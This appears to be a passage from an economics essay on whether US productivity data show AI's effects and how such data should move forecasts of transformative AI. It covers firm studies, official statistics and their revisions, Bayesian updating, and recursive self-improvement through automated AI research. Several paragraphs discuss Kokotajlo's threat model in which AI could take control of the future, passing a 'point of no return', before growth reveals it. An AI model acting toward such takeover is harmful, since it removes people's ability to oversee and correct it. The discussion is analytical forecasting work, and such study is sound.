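Other settings show clearer gains. The economist Alex Imas reviews several dozen studies in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, and the table describes five of them.

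| Workers | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support staff | 5,172 agents who got an AI assistant at different times | 14–15% more issues resolved per hour, and 30–35% more for novices |
| Software developers at three companies | Randomised trials, nearly 5,000 people | 26% more finished code changes, but the success rate of software builds fell 5.5 points |
| Management consultants | 758 people, some with GPT-4 | 25% faster on suitable tasks, 19 points worse on an unsuitable one |
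| Breast-screening radiologists in Sweden | Randomised trial, 105,934 women | 44% fewer readings of scans, 29% more cancers found |
| Small-business owners in Kenya | 640 people, five months with an AI adviser | No average effect on revenue or profit |

The Kenyan trial measured business earnings and found no effect on average. Owners who were already doing well earned about 15% more, while the weakest earned 8% to 10% less. The Swedish trial has the most impressive result, probably because AI took over a whole step. Two radiologists normally read every scan, but in the AI group most scans needed only one.

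### From code to released software

Software is the best place to see how a gain on one task turns into final output, because programmers record each stage of their work. They save a batch of changes as a commit, ask colleagues to check it in a pull request, and publish a release for users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and uses Microsoft's records to identify when each one started using AI. It matches each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today are using it privately.

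Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer raised the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180%. With all three, developers produced:

- 17.3 times as many lines of code
- 2.8 times as many commits
- 2.5 times as many pull requests
- 1.5 times as many active projects
- 1.3 times as many releases

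Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by the people who still have to review, test and publish the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. If code and human review have equal weight at one stage, and both start at 1, this elasticity implies:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−⅓)

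Doubling the amount of code while review stays fixed raises output by 21%. Quadrupling it raises output by 25%, and an unlimited supply by only 26%. In this model, better coding tools add almost nothing once human review is the bottleneck, but a tool that could also review code would remove the limit. The estimate describes how firms worked between 2022 and 2026, so it could go out of date quickly.

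Even the 30% rise in releases may overstate the benefit. From mid-2025, more new apps appeared across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and their data leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses.

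The choice of measure greatly affects a national forecast. Suppose programmers earn 3% of national income and all use AI. If we multiply their output gain by their share of income, as Acemoglu does, a 180% gain would raise national output by about 5.4%, while a 30% gain would raise it by 0.9%, or a little over 0.2 percentage points a year over four years.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers of business software at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

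Output changed little when the company gave the order, but it came close to the target of doubling in the tenth month. A developer's output rose about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 50% to AI, not the full doubling. The gains were largest for newer code and almost absent for old code.

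Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, while automated reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is a good sign for quality, although some software faults take longer than a few months to appear. He and colleagues regard the company as closer to an upper bound than to an average firm.

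AI companies report larger jumps. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code rose far more than anything else they measured, which is a reason for caution. Even if Kwa is right, the companies that build leading AI models employ so few people that doubling their researchers' output would barely show up in national productivity figures.

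### What executives report

By the end of 2025, more than 80% of firms in the four-country survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives, most of whose firms already used AI, expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year, with output 0.8% higher and employment 0.7% lower.

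Baslandze and colleagues asked finance chiefs in late 2025 how much AI had changed productivity at their firms, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. Their direct estimates of the productivity gain averaged 1.8% for 2025. The gain implied by revenue per employee was smaller, about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. They expected the implied gains to roughly double in 2026.

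Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects improvements that have not yet brought in revenue. Another possible explanation is that the finance chiefs overestimate AI's help, as the developers in METR's trial did. Both could be true. The revenue figure is also an imperfect measure, because revenue per employee rises when a firm charges more or takes customers from a rival, and neither adds to national output. Taken at face value, the figure would explain roughly a quarter of the 2.2% growth in US labour productivity in 2025.

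European studies give mixed evidence. Imas describes a study of more than 12,000 firms, surveyed from 2019 to 2024, which estimates that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. Firms that also spent more on training gained considerably more, as the theory of complementary investment predicts. A Danish study linked surveys to official records for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. It found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. The Danish records don't measure output, though, so workers might have produced more in the same hours for the same pay, and employers might have kept the gains.

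### The official figures

On 5 November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that nonfarm output per hour had grown at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. Growth over the year was 2.1%, according to its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. On 8 December BLS raised the quarterly figure to 4.9% and the yearly figure to 2.4%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The revision followed an upgrade to GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%.

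The latest estimate of US productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 is a strong 4.9%. The growth was not broad, since manufacturing productivity fell 0.5%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026). The quarter supplied about half of the year's growth.

The same thing happened a year earlier, when BLS's first estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2025 was also 4.9%. The Productivity Institute, a British research centre, noted that growth over the year was only 1.9%. Trading Economics' *US Labor Productivity Beats Forecasts in Q4* lists growth of only 1.6% and 0.8% for the next two quarters. A forecaster who had announced an AI boom based on one quarter would have had to retract the claim within months.

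Revisions have been large, both upward and downward, as the estimates for three recent quarters show. The first estimate for the second quarter of 2026 comes from Newsroom America, and the others from BLS and the reports already named.

| Quarter | First estimate (%, annual rate) | Later estimate (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 | +0.7 |
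| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6 | 4.9 | +1.3 |

Annual figures are steadier, and they do not show productivity growth speeding up as AI spread. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that labour productivity grew 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. TFP growth fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, which accounts for most of the slowdown. TFP growth has also been erratic, at 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022 and 1.6% in 2023, according to the longer series in FRED. It was fastest during the recovery from the pandemic, before most people had heard of generative AI, and it slowed in 2025, when many more people were using it at work.

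One year's slowdown is weak evidence because the series is so volatile. Preliminary TFP is also less reliable because BLS divides capital into 6 types for the latest year instead of the usual 90, which hides any shift within equipment from ordinary machines to AI chips. Chips lose value fast, so growth accounting gives them more weight than ordinary machines of the same value. If the shift to chips was large in 2025, capital grew faster than the preliminary figure shows, and BLS will probably revise TFP growth down.

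### What else moves output per hour

The business cycle can raise output per hour for a while, because nervous firms stop hiring before their sales fall. Reuters reports that payrolls grew by only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026 and that the economy lost jobs in November. It suggests that the productivity surge could explain weak hiring in a growing economy. But the surge could also be a result of weak hiring, if cautious employers are getting more out of existing staff, and the gain would then disappear once they hire again.

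The pandemic distorted earlier productivity data. Firms laid off their less-skilled workers first in 2020, which raised the measured skill of the average worker. BLS's measure of labour composition rose 2.8% that year and fell 0.8% the next. Average growth rates measured from the end of 2019 avoid the worst of this distortion, but they are comparable with those of earlier business cycles only if the final quarter is also a peak, which nobody knows until later.

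Early in 2026, BLS's annual benchmark cut its estimate of payroll growth by about 403,000 jobs, or around a quarter of one percent of all payroll jobs. On its own, this raised estimated productivity by about a quarter of a percentage point. The correction probably made the figures more accurate. But the increase came from a revised job count, and it is as large as the bottom of The Economist's range for AI's whole contribution to a year's growth.

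Immigration to the United States fell sharply in 2025, which can raise measured productivity in two ways. With fewer new workers, each worker has more equipment on average, and the mix of jobs shifts away from low-paid industries, where many recent immigrants work. Suppose 90 workers each produce $60 an hour and ten each produce $30. If one of the ten leaves, average output rises from $57.00 to $57.27 an hour, or 0.5%, though nobody has become more productive. BLS's adjustment for labour composition removes part of this second effect from TFP, but the headline figure for output per hour includes all of it.

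Lower immigration also makes slow job growth harder to interpret. An economy with fewer people looking for work adds fewer jobs even if AI replaces no workers.

**The data centre boom.** Building data centres adds to output, and the companies that run them need very few workers. If one hour of work in every thousand moves from an ordinary firm producing $50 an hour to a cloud company producing $500, national output per hour rises 0.9%. Carollo and colleagues note that AI developers already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. These developers' sales measure what customers pay for AI, not how much more customers produce with it. Oliner and Sichel similarly had to separate the firms that made computers from the firms that used them in the 1990s.

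The capital figures show little sign of this effect so far. Information equipment added 0.3 percentage points to capital growth in 2024, the latest year with detailed data, and its contribution had shrunk for two years in a row. Capital deepening added less to labour productivity growth in 2025 (0.9 points) than in 2024 (1.1). The largest data centre projects may not have been running by then, so 2026 could look different.

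### The dispute over the pickup

Erik Brynjolfsson, who did much of the early work on computers and firms, believes the take-off has begun. He has a $400 bet with Robert Gordon on how fast productivity will grow this decade, though Marketplace (2025) reports that he cares more about the reputation at stake than the money. According to Imas's summary, Brynjolfsson pointed in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 to the lower payroll count alongside GDP growth of 3.7% in the final quarter of 2025. He estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and argued that firms were moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to the harvest phase.

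Later data have weakened this case. BLS first estimated that nonfarm output grew 2.6% in that quarter, then cut the figure to 1.5% and later to 1.3%. Average productivity in 2025 was 2.1% or 2.2% higher than in 2024. Brynjolfsson's figure is closer to the growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, which BLS first estimated at 2.8%. FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) gives the revised figure of 2.5%.

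The harvest argument also does not fit well with Brynjolfsson's own J-curve model. Many firms were still starting to use AI in 2025, which under the model would put them near the beginning of the curve, when official figures should have understated growth.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, had doubted that AI was visible in productivity data but changed his mind in March 2026. By then, labour productivity was 2.2% above the level CBO had projected in January 2020, and its average growth since the end of 2019 was the second highest of any business cycle since 1973. Furman also cited the growing number of studies of firms. Imas, who had written that micro-level gains were not yet visible in aggregate data, revised his summary the same month.

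Furman has good evidence that productivity has beaten expectations, but the evidence that AI caused this is weaker. A gain of 2.2% over six years is less than 0.4 percentage points a year, and the period began almost three years before ChatGPT's release.

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board rely on that timing when they attribute the pickup mainly to earlier causes. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects later, and they think growth may rise further over the next several years. In a July note, other Federal Reserve economists similarly described AI's effects as concentrated in investment, with limited signs of a broader change in output or jobs, even though financial markets had reacted strongly (Federal Reserve 2026).

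Other economists see little or no effect from AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues from aggregate data that AI is missing from the figures for employment, productivity and inflation. His argument is more vulnerable than Carl Benedikt Frey's argument about bottlenecks, which would still hold after a quarter or two of strong productivity growth. An effect of 0.3 percentage points a year would matter a great deal over time, but it would not show up in the data Slok cites.

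Industry data should be more informative, because industries that use AI heavily can be compared with those that don't. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a bulletin from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that productivity has grown faster since late 2022 in industries with higher AI adoption. But a small group of industries produced most of the national pickup, and differences in AI adoption explain little about which industries those were. Syverson (2026) ran a similar comparison, weighting each sector by its effect on the national total. He also found a positive relationship but could not clearly rule out chance.

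Growth in 2025 was also narrow, with TFP rising in only 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to BLS figures reported by Targeted News Service. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, estimate AI's effect indirectly. In their baseline model, AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but this is an early estimate and they tested more than one model.

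An AI contribution to productivity growth of a few tenths of a percentage point in 2025 fits most of this evidence. It is roughly what the finance chiefs' revenue figures imply, and it is small enough that industry comparisons could miss it. A contribution of a full point through TFP is much harder to believe, because TFP grew only 0.8% that year, so everything else that affects it would have had to lower it on net. There is no annual TFP figure for 2026 yet, and the quarterly figures range from 0.8% to 4.9%.

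## How far productivity figures should move an AI timeline

If AI added a few tenths of a percentage point to productivity growth in 2025, that fits both a future in which AI turns out to be a useful but ordinary technology and one in which transformative AI is five years away but most of AI's effects take longer than that to reach the official data. How far the figure should move a timeline depends on how much productivity growth would differ between those two futures by now, which depends mostly on how long AI's effects take to appear in the data.

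### From a model's abilities to a published figure

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the path from a new AI method to its economic effects into four stages: invention (a new method, such as the large language model), innovation (a product that uses it), adoption (a person or firm decides to use the product) and diffusion (the wider social process, which may need changes to firms, norms and laws). In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan pairs the stages with four kinds of evidence: benchmarks, trials of how much a tool helps people at work, surveys, and economic indicators. Productivity statistics belong to the last stage, and statisticians then need more time to compile them.

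The table gives a short and a long delay for each link, mostly from cases already described.

| Link | Short delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to product | Almost none, for a better chatbot | Over two decades, for self-driving cars |
| Product to use | Three years for 41% of American workers to use generative AI | Under 1% of ChatGPT users chose "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after release |
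| Use to reorganisation | Five to seven years, for firms with computers | Nearly forty years, for factories with electric motors |
| Reorganisation to output | A few months, at a wholesaler that changed how it handled stock | Years, at factories where AI first lowered output |
| Output to statistic | 40 days for a first estimate | About five years until most revisions stop |

These delays overlap because some firms start to reorganise while others are still buying, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. But if the total were four years, productivity figures for 2026 would mostly reflect what firms could do with the models of 2022.

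Better AI might shorten the first four delays, but it would do little to shorten the last, because economists need several years of data to tell a new trend from a temporary improvement. Only a very large change, such as a jump to 10% growth, would be obvious sooner.

### Forecasts that use economic data and forecasts that do not

The most direct way to use economic data is to extrapolate past growth. David Roodman fitted a model to ten thousand years of world output and projected when output would reach infinity, with a median date of 2047. Output becomes infinite in the model because growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. If output doubles in 40 years, then in 20, then in 10, and so on, endless doublings fit into 80 years. Infinite output is impossible, so the date is better read as the time by which the pattern must break.

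The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), calculates that Roodman's model would put the median date for transformative AI at 2037. Kokotajlo doesn't trust the method, and notes that other people conclude from the same history that the acceleration is over, because world growth has stagnated over the past century or so. He thinks it very unlikely that anything but AI could speed up the world economy within about twenty years. If he is right, using growth to predict AI is like using global temperature to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

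In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus builds formal tests and models an economy in which growth accelerates sharply once advances in computing and AI cross a threshold. The outcome depends on how easily information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour. If replacement is easy, firms spend heavily on computing as it gets cheaper, and its share of income rises. If replacement is hard, computing gets so cheap that its share shrinks, and scarce inputs hold growth back. Nordhaus concluded that the threshold was not near. A forum summary of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, gives his conclusion as not before 2100.

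Two of Nordhaus's six tests check whether productivity growth is rising and whether capital's share of income is heading towards 100%. Productivity growth was slowing when he ran them. Both are sensible tests of whether an economic acceleration has begun, but much weaker tests of whether one will begin in ten years, because productivity and income shares come at the end of the chain in the table.

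Long-term interest rates can reflect expected growth before output changes, so forecasters can use them earlier than productivity figures. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and firms that expect fast growth want to borrow more, so both should push up long-term interest rates after inflation. In the standard textbook formula, three extra percentage points of expected annual growth raise the real rate by about three points if people moderately dislike uneven consumption. But rates reflect what investors believe, and investors may be as slow to notice a change as everyone else.

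Surveys of expected growth have the same weakness, because respondents may simply be extrapolating from recent growth. In the 1990s, a rule based only on past productivity growth reproduced the average answer of professional forecasters quite well. If economists still form their views that way, a forecaster who lengthens a timeline once for weak productivity and again for economists' pessimism is counting the same data twice.

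Other methods don't use economic data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main trends. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. A forecaster can extend these trends to the level estimated to be enough for transformative AI, as Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy roughly did. Other forecasters extend trends in task performance, such as METR's measure of the longest task a model can usually complete, based on how long the task takes a human.

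Even these methods depend on the economy, because somebody has to pay for the chips. If spending on AI computing were 1% of GDP and tripled every year, it would reach 27% of GDP in three years. Spending growth would have to slow well before then unless AI had started to raise output. Years of weak productivity could therefore delay transformative AI by limiting investment in it, even if they were no evidence of what the models can do.

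### The updating rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence justifies:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 30% chance is odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. The probabilities in the examples below are invented for illustration.

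Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years. The year's productivity figures then show ordinary growth of about 2%. The forecaster thinks such figures had an 80% chance of appearing if transformative AI is near and a 90% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89, so the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.38 and the forecast drops from 30% to about 28%.

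Suppose instead that output per hour grows 5% a year for three years, and that this figure holds up after revision. No era since 1948 has averaged more than 3.3%. The forecaster gives such a surge a 10% chance if transformative AI is near and a 0.5% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 20, which raises the odds from 0.43 to 8.6 and the forecast from 30% to about 90%.

The absence of a productivity surge is weak evidence because the forecaster did not expect one even if transformative AI was near. Three years without a surge had a probability of 0.90 if transformative AI was near and 0.995 if it was not, which again lowers the forecaster's probability that it is near from 30% to about 28%.

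The 90% is much shakier than the 28%, because it assumes that a surge has only a 0.005 chance of happening without transformative AI. If that chance were 0.02, the same evidence would give 68%, and at 0.05 it would give 46%. The historical record is too short to show which number is right. The 79 years since 1947 contain about 26 separate three-year stretches, and an event with a 0.02 chance in each would be absent from all of them more than half the time.

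A boom on the scale of 1997–2005 would justify a much smaller change than a 5% surge would, since such a boom has already happened without transformative AI. If one were twice as likely with transformative AI near as without it, a 30% probability that transformative AI is near would rise to 46%. A single strong quarter, such as the 4.9% first reported for the third quarter of 2025, should barely change the forecast.

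### How the answer changes with the horizon

An ordinary year is poor evidence about the next ten years but better evidence about the next two. The table splits the forecaster's 30% by date and gives each period its own likelihoods, chosen so that the ten-year totals match the examples above. Each new chance is the starting chance times the likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all four rows.

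| Arrival of transformative AI | Starting chance | Likelihood of an ordinary year | Chance after an ordinary year | Likelihood of a surge | Chance after a surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 5% | 0.50 | 2.9% | 0.30 | 45% |
| In 3 to 5 years | 10% | 0.80 | 9.2% | 0.12 | 36% |
| In 6 to 10 years | 15% | 0.90 | 15.5% | 0.02 | 9% |
| Later or never | 70% | 0.90 | 72.4% | 0.005 | 10% |

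After the ordinary year, the chance of arrival within two years falls by more than two-fifths. The chance within five years falls from 15% to 12%, and within ten years from 30% to 28%. The chance of arrival in years six to ten rises slightly, because the data are evidence against the earlier dates but not the later ones.

Several ordinary years of productivity growth are stronger evidence than one, but they are not fully independent. Applying the 0.89 factor once for each of five years would lower 30% to 19%, which overstates the evidence if the years share a cause. If transformative AI is near and firms are just slow to reorganise, the same slowness would produce all five ordinary years, and the second to fifth would add little to the first.

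An ordinary year of productivity growth also matters more when a forecast has a fixed end date that is getting close. A forecaster who always looks ten years ahead can give little weight to each ordinary year. But a forecaster who in 2026 gave a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2036 can't do the same in 2034, because ordinary growth is much less likely if transformative AI is at most two years away.

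### Whether growth comes too late to be a guide

The 0.8 in the first example combines two rival views of how AI will reach the economy. Suppose that, if transformative AI is near, output is equally likely to rise early or not. An ordinary year might have a probability of 0.7 if output rises early and 0.9 if it doesn't, which averages 0.8. Most of the dispute over productivity and timelines is about how much weight to give each case.

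Some people expect large early gains. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so on that view economic growth would be extraordinary well before the most powerful systems arrived. If an ordinary year had only a 50% chance of occurring with transformative AI near, observing one would cut the forecast from 30% to 19%. Kokotajlo reports a stronger version, put to him before 2021, that anyone who gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 should give nearly 50% to world growth of 8% a year by 2025. World growth in 2025 was far below 8%, so a forecaster who held that view should now consider transformative AI by 2032 very unlikely.

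Kokotajlo rejects inferring AI timelines from productivity figures. He thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but perhaps through different AI abilities and with different delays. Anyone who expects the loss and the growth to coincide has to show that those abilities are closely related and the delays similar.

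AI could easily become politically important before it speeds up economic growth. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs but could still be worth having as an adviser to a political faction. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best systems off the market.

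Kokotajlo also argues that if the important abilities arrive together, AI will go quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything, with no warning from growth. If they arrive separately, the ones that raise output could come before or after the dangerous ones. He concludes that growth is a noisy guide, but accepts that it might still come first.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world output seemed to be on the same path as in antiquity and did not pick up much until around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, replied that growth was already speeding up by 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, though he thought most of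 his argument still held. That concession makes American productivity more relevant than his essay suggests.

The best objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to take control of the future, so some gains in output should come first. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth needs AI to automate an unusually large share of tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then it could probably also take control in at least one way. This seems right for growth of 10% or 20% a year, but less convincing for an extra half a percentage point, which AI could add by speeding up a small share of tasks. Statisticians would struggle to detect such a small increase, though, so in practice his conclusion holds for now.

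In a forum discussion of Eli Dourado's essay *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, a commenter argued that if AI has had little economic effect, people should become less confident that AI progress brings economic gains before transformative AI arrives, rather than conclude that AI is progressing more slowly or will progress in a sudden jump. A year of ordinary productivity growth lowers the weight on the route with gains along the way, and some of that weight should go to the other routes.

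### Whether slow diffusion is itself the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kokotajlo that output lags far behind ability, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades because people and institutions change slowly, however fast the models improve.

Their evidence is mostly about how organisations use AI. They compiled about 50 applications in which organisations use statistical predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as who is likely to commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old techniques. One reason is that complicated models fail in ways their developers don't foresee. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The data used to develop it included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool had learned partly from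 diagnoses doctors had already made.

Slow adoption also slows product improvement. A self-driving car company needs data from real roads to improve its cars, and can only add cars as fast as safety allows. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that these limits would apply even if developers could speed up progress in AI methods without restriction.

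Narayanan and Kapoor's argument should change a forecaster's prior more than the likelihood ratio for productivity data. Someone who accepts it would start with perhaps a 5% chance of an economic transformation within ten years instead of 30%, and ordinary productivity figures would then hardly change that estimate. The figures also do little to settle the disagreement between them and their opponents, since both sides predicted a weak 2025. In a later piece in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they warn readers against treating a disappointing model release as support for their view, because they never claimed that models would stop improving.

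*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI will follow the pattern of past technologies, because effects that are gradual at first can stop being gradual. That is a fair criticism of the historical argument. Electricity and computers both needed people to operate the machines, and systems that did whole jobs on their own might spread more like a new supplier than a new tool. The criticism doesn't answer the argument about hospitals and roads, where regulators and the need for real-world testing would slow down an excellent system as well as a poor one.

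Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that how far productivity figures should move a timeline depends on whether developers can create AI with general human abilities in the laboratory. If AI has to learn most of its skills on the job, diffusion limits its abilities as well as its economic effects, and weak adoption figures are good evidence of a long timeline. If laboratories can develop those skills on their own, adoption figures are nearly irrelevant until late in the timeline.

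### AI research as a path around diffusion

An AI company can adopt its own models more easily than any other customer can. It can use a new model the day it is ready, without needing a sales team, regulatory approval or changes to an old factory. If the company uses the model for AI research, the better model helps to make the next one. Economists call this kind of loop recursive self-improvement, and it could run for some time inside a few firms.

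*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the strong form of the idea: robots may take longer, and doctors and lawyers may adopt AI slowly, but once models can automate AI research, "that's enough", because millions of automated researchers would solve the remaining problems.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when the loop would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities:

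return to research × response of research to ability × response of ability to efficiency > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If the product is below one, each round of improvement yields a smaller proportional gain than the last, and progress fades unless people keep adding inputs. If it is above one, each round yields a larger proportional gain.

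Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the response of ability to efficiency at 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On that estimate, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The remaining quantity is how much more research a company gets done for each extra point. If that is more than about 15%, the product of the three exceeds one.

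Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity rises 9% for each point a model gains in score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Self-reports have been a bad guide before, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

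The 9% average is below the threshold, but it covers more than a year in which the effect was growing, so the latest rate could be higher. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9% a point, but the latest rate would be about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

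Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone could sustain the resulting acceleration at about 50%. It gives about 65% for better chip designs alone and 80% for making more chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a 60% chance that such an explosion would produce more than three years of progress in one year. These numbers come from models with uncertain inputs and are best read as the considered judgment of people who take the possibility seriously.

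The early stages of a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve its own algorithms would barely show up in national statistics. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. The loop needs only the narrow abilities, plus money for chips, which can come from one company's revenue. Suppose a company earns $30 billion in a $30 trillion economy. If its revenue triples, it can afford three times as many chips, but the extra $60 billion is 0.2% of GDP, which is less than an ordinary revision to the GDP figures.

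A forecaster who thinks this is the likely route should therefore raise the probability of an ordinary year, given that transformative AI is near, from 0.8 towards 0.9. At 0.9 the likelihood ratio is 1, and the forecast stays at 30%. Weak productivity is then evidence neither for nor against transformative AI being near, since ordinary years are just as common when no such loop exists.

### Objections to the research path

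Computing power could run short. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A laboratory with a million automated researchers but no additional chips might have a long queue of untested ideas. Some improvements in algorithms also work only at larger scales, so they stay unused until someone builds a larger machine. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

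The gains could also stop after a short burst. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the computing for that part to zero, the total would fall by half. Efficiency would double, perhaps very quickly, and then stall until somebody found a way to improve the other part.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so an AI that improves its own design can't remove them. In 2025 they also thought researchers were nowhere near automating recursive self-improvement, a judgment that has held up less well than the rest of their argument. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

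In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek take a position between the two sides. They conclude from a review of economic models that automating all production would dramatically raise growth, and that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not produce it alone.

The strongest recent model of the research path includes the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and reaches a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. The simulation also automates 5% of the work in other sectors, and higher output funds more research. Bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation spreads fast enough.

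So the research path probably only postpones the need for diffusion. Transformative AI has to show up in output eventually, and on this path it would do so late and then fast. Firms in the 1990s needed about six years to get the full return on their computers, and a forecaster who waited for a settled productivity trend would use up most of that time.

### Where the computer comparison holds

Computers are a good guide to the later steps between AI progress and measured productivity, because firms still have to redesign their work, a small input still has little effect on the total, and statisticians still need years to revise the data. The 1990s also give some support for a likelihood ratio close to 1. Output per hour grew an ordinary 1.1% in 1995, two years before the strongest period of growth in the postwar record began.

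The comparison is weaker for the earlier links. Computers did contribute to their own improvement, because engineers used them to design better chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies feed back on themselves in some way, but they also cite evidence that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors took an ever-growing research effort. People did that research, so the feedback was far too weak to accelerate progress without more researchers. If AI can supply the researchers as well as the tools, that limit may not apply.

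Forecasters can use the 1990s to estimate how long customers will take to benefit from AI. They have no comparable record for a technology that does its own research, so they have to base the probability of that case on evidence about the AI laboratories.

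## What weak productivity figures say about AI risk

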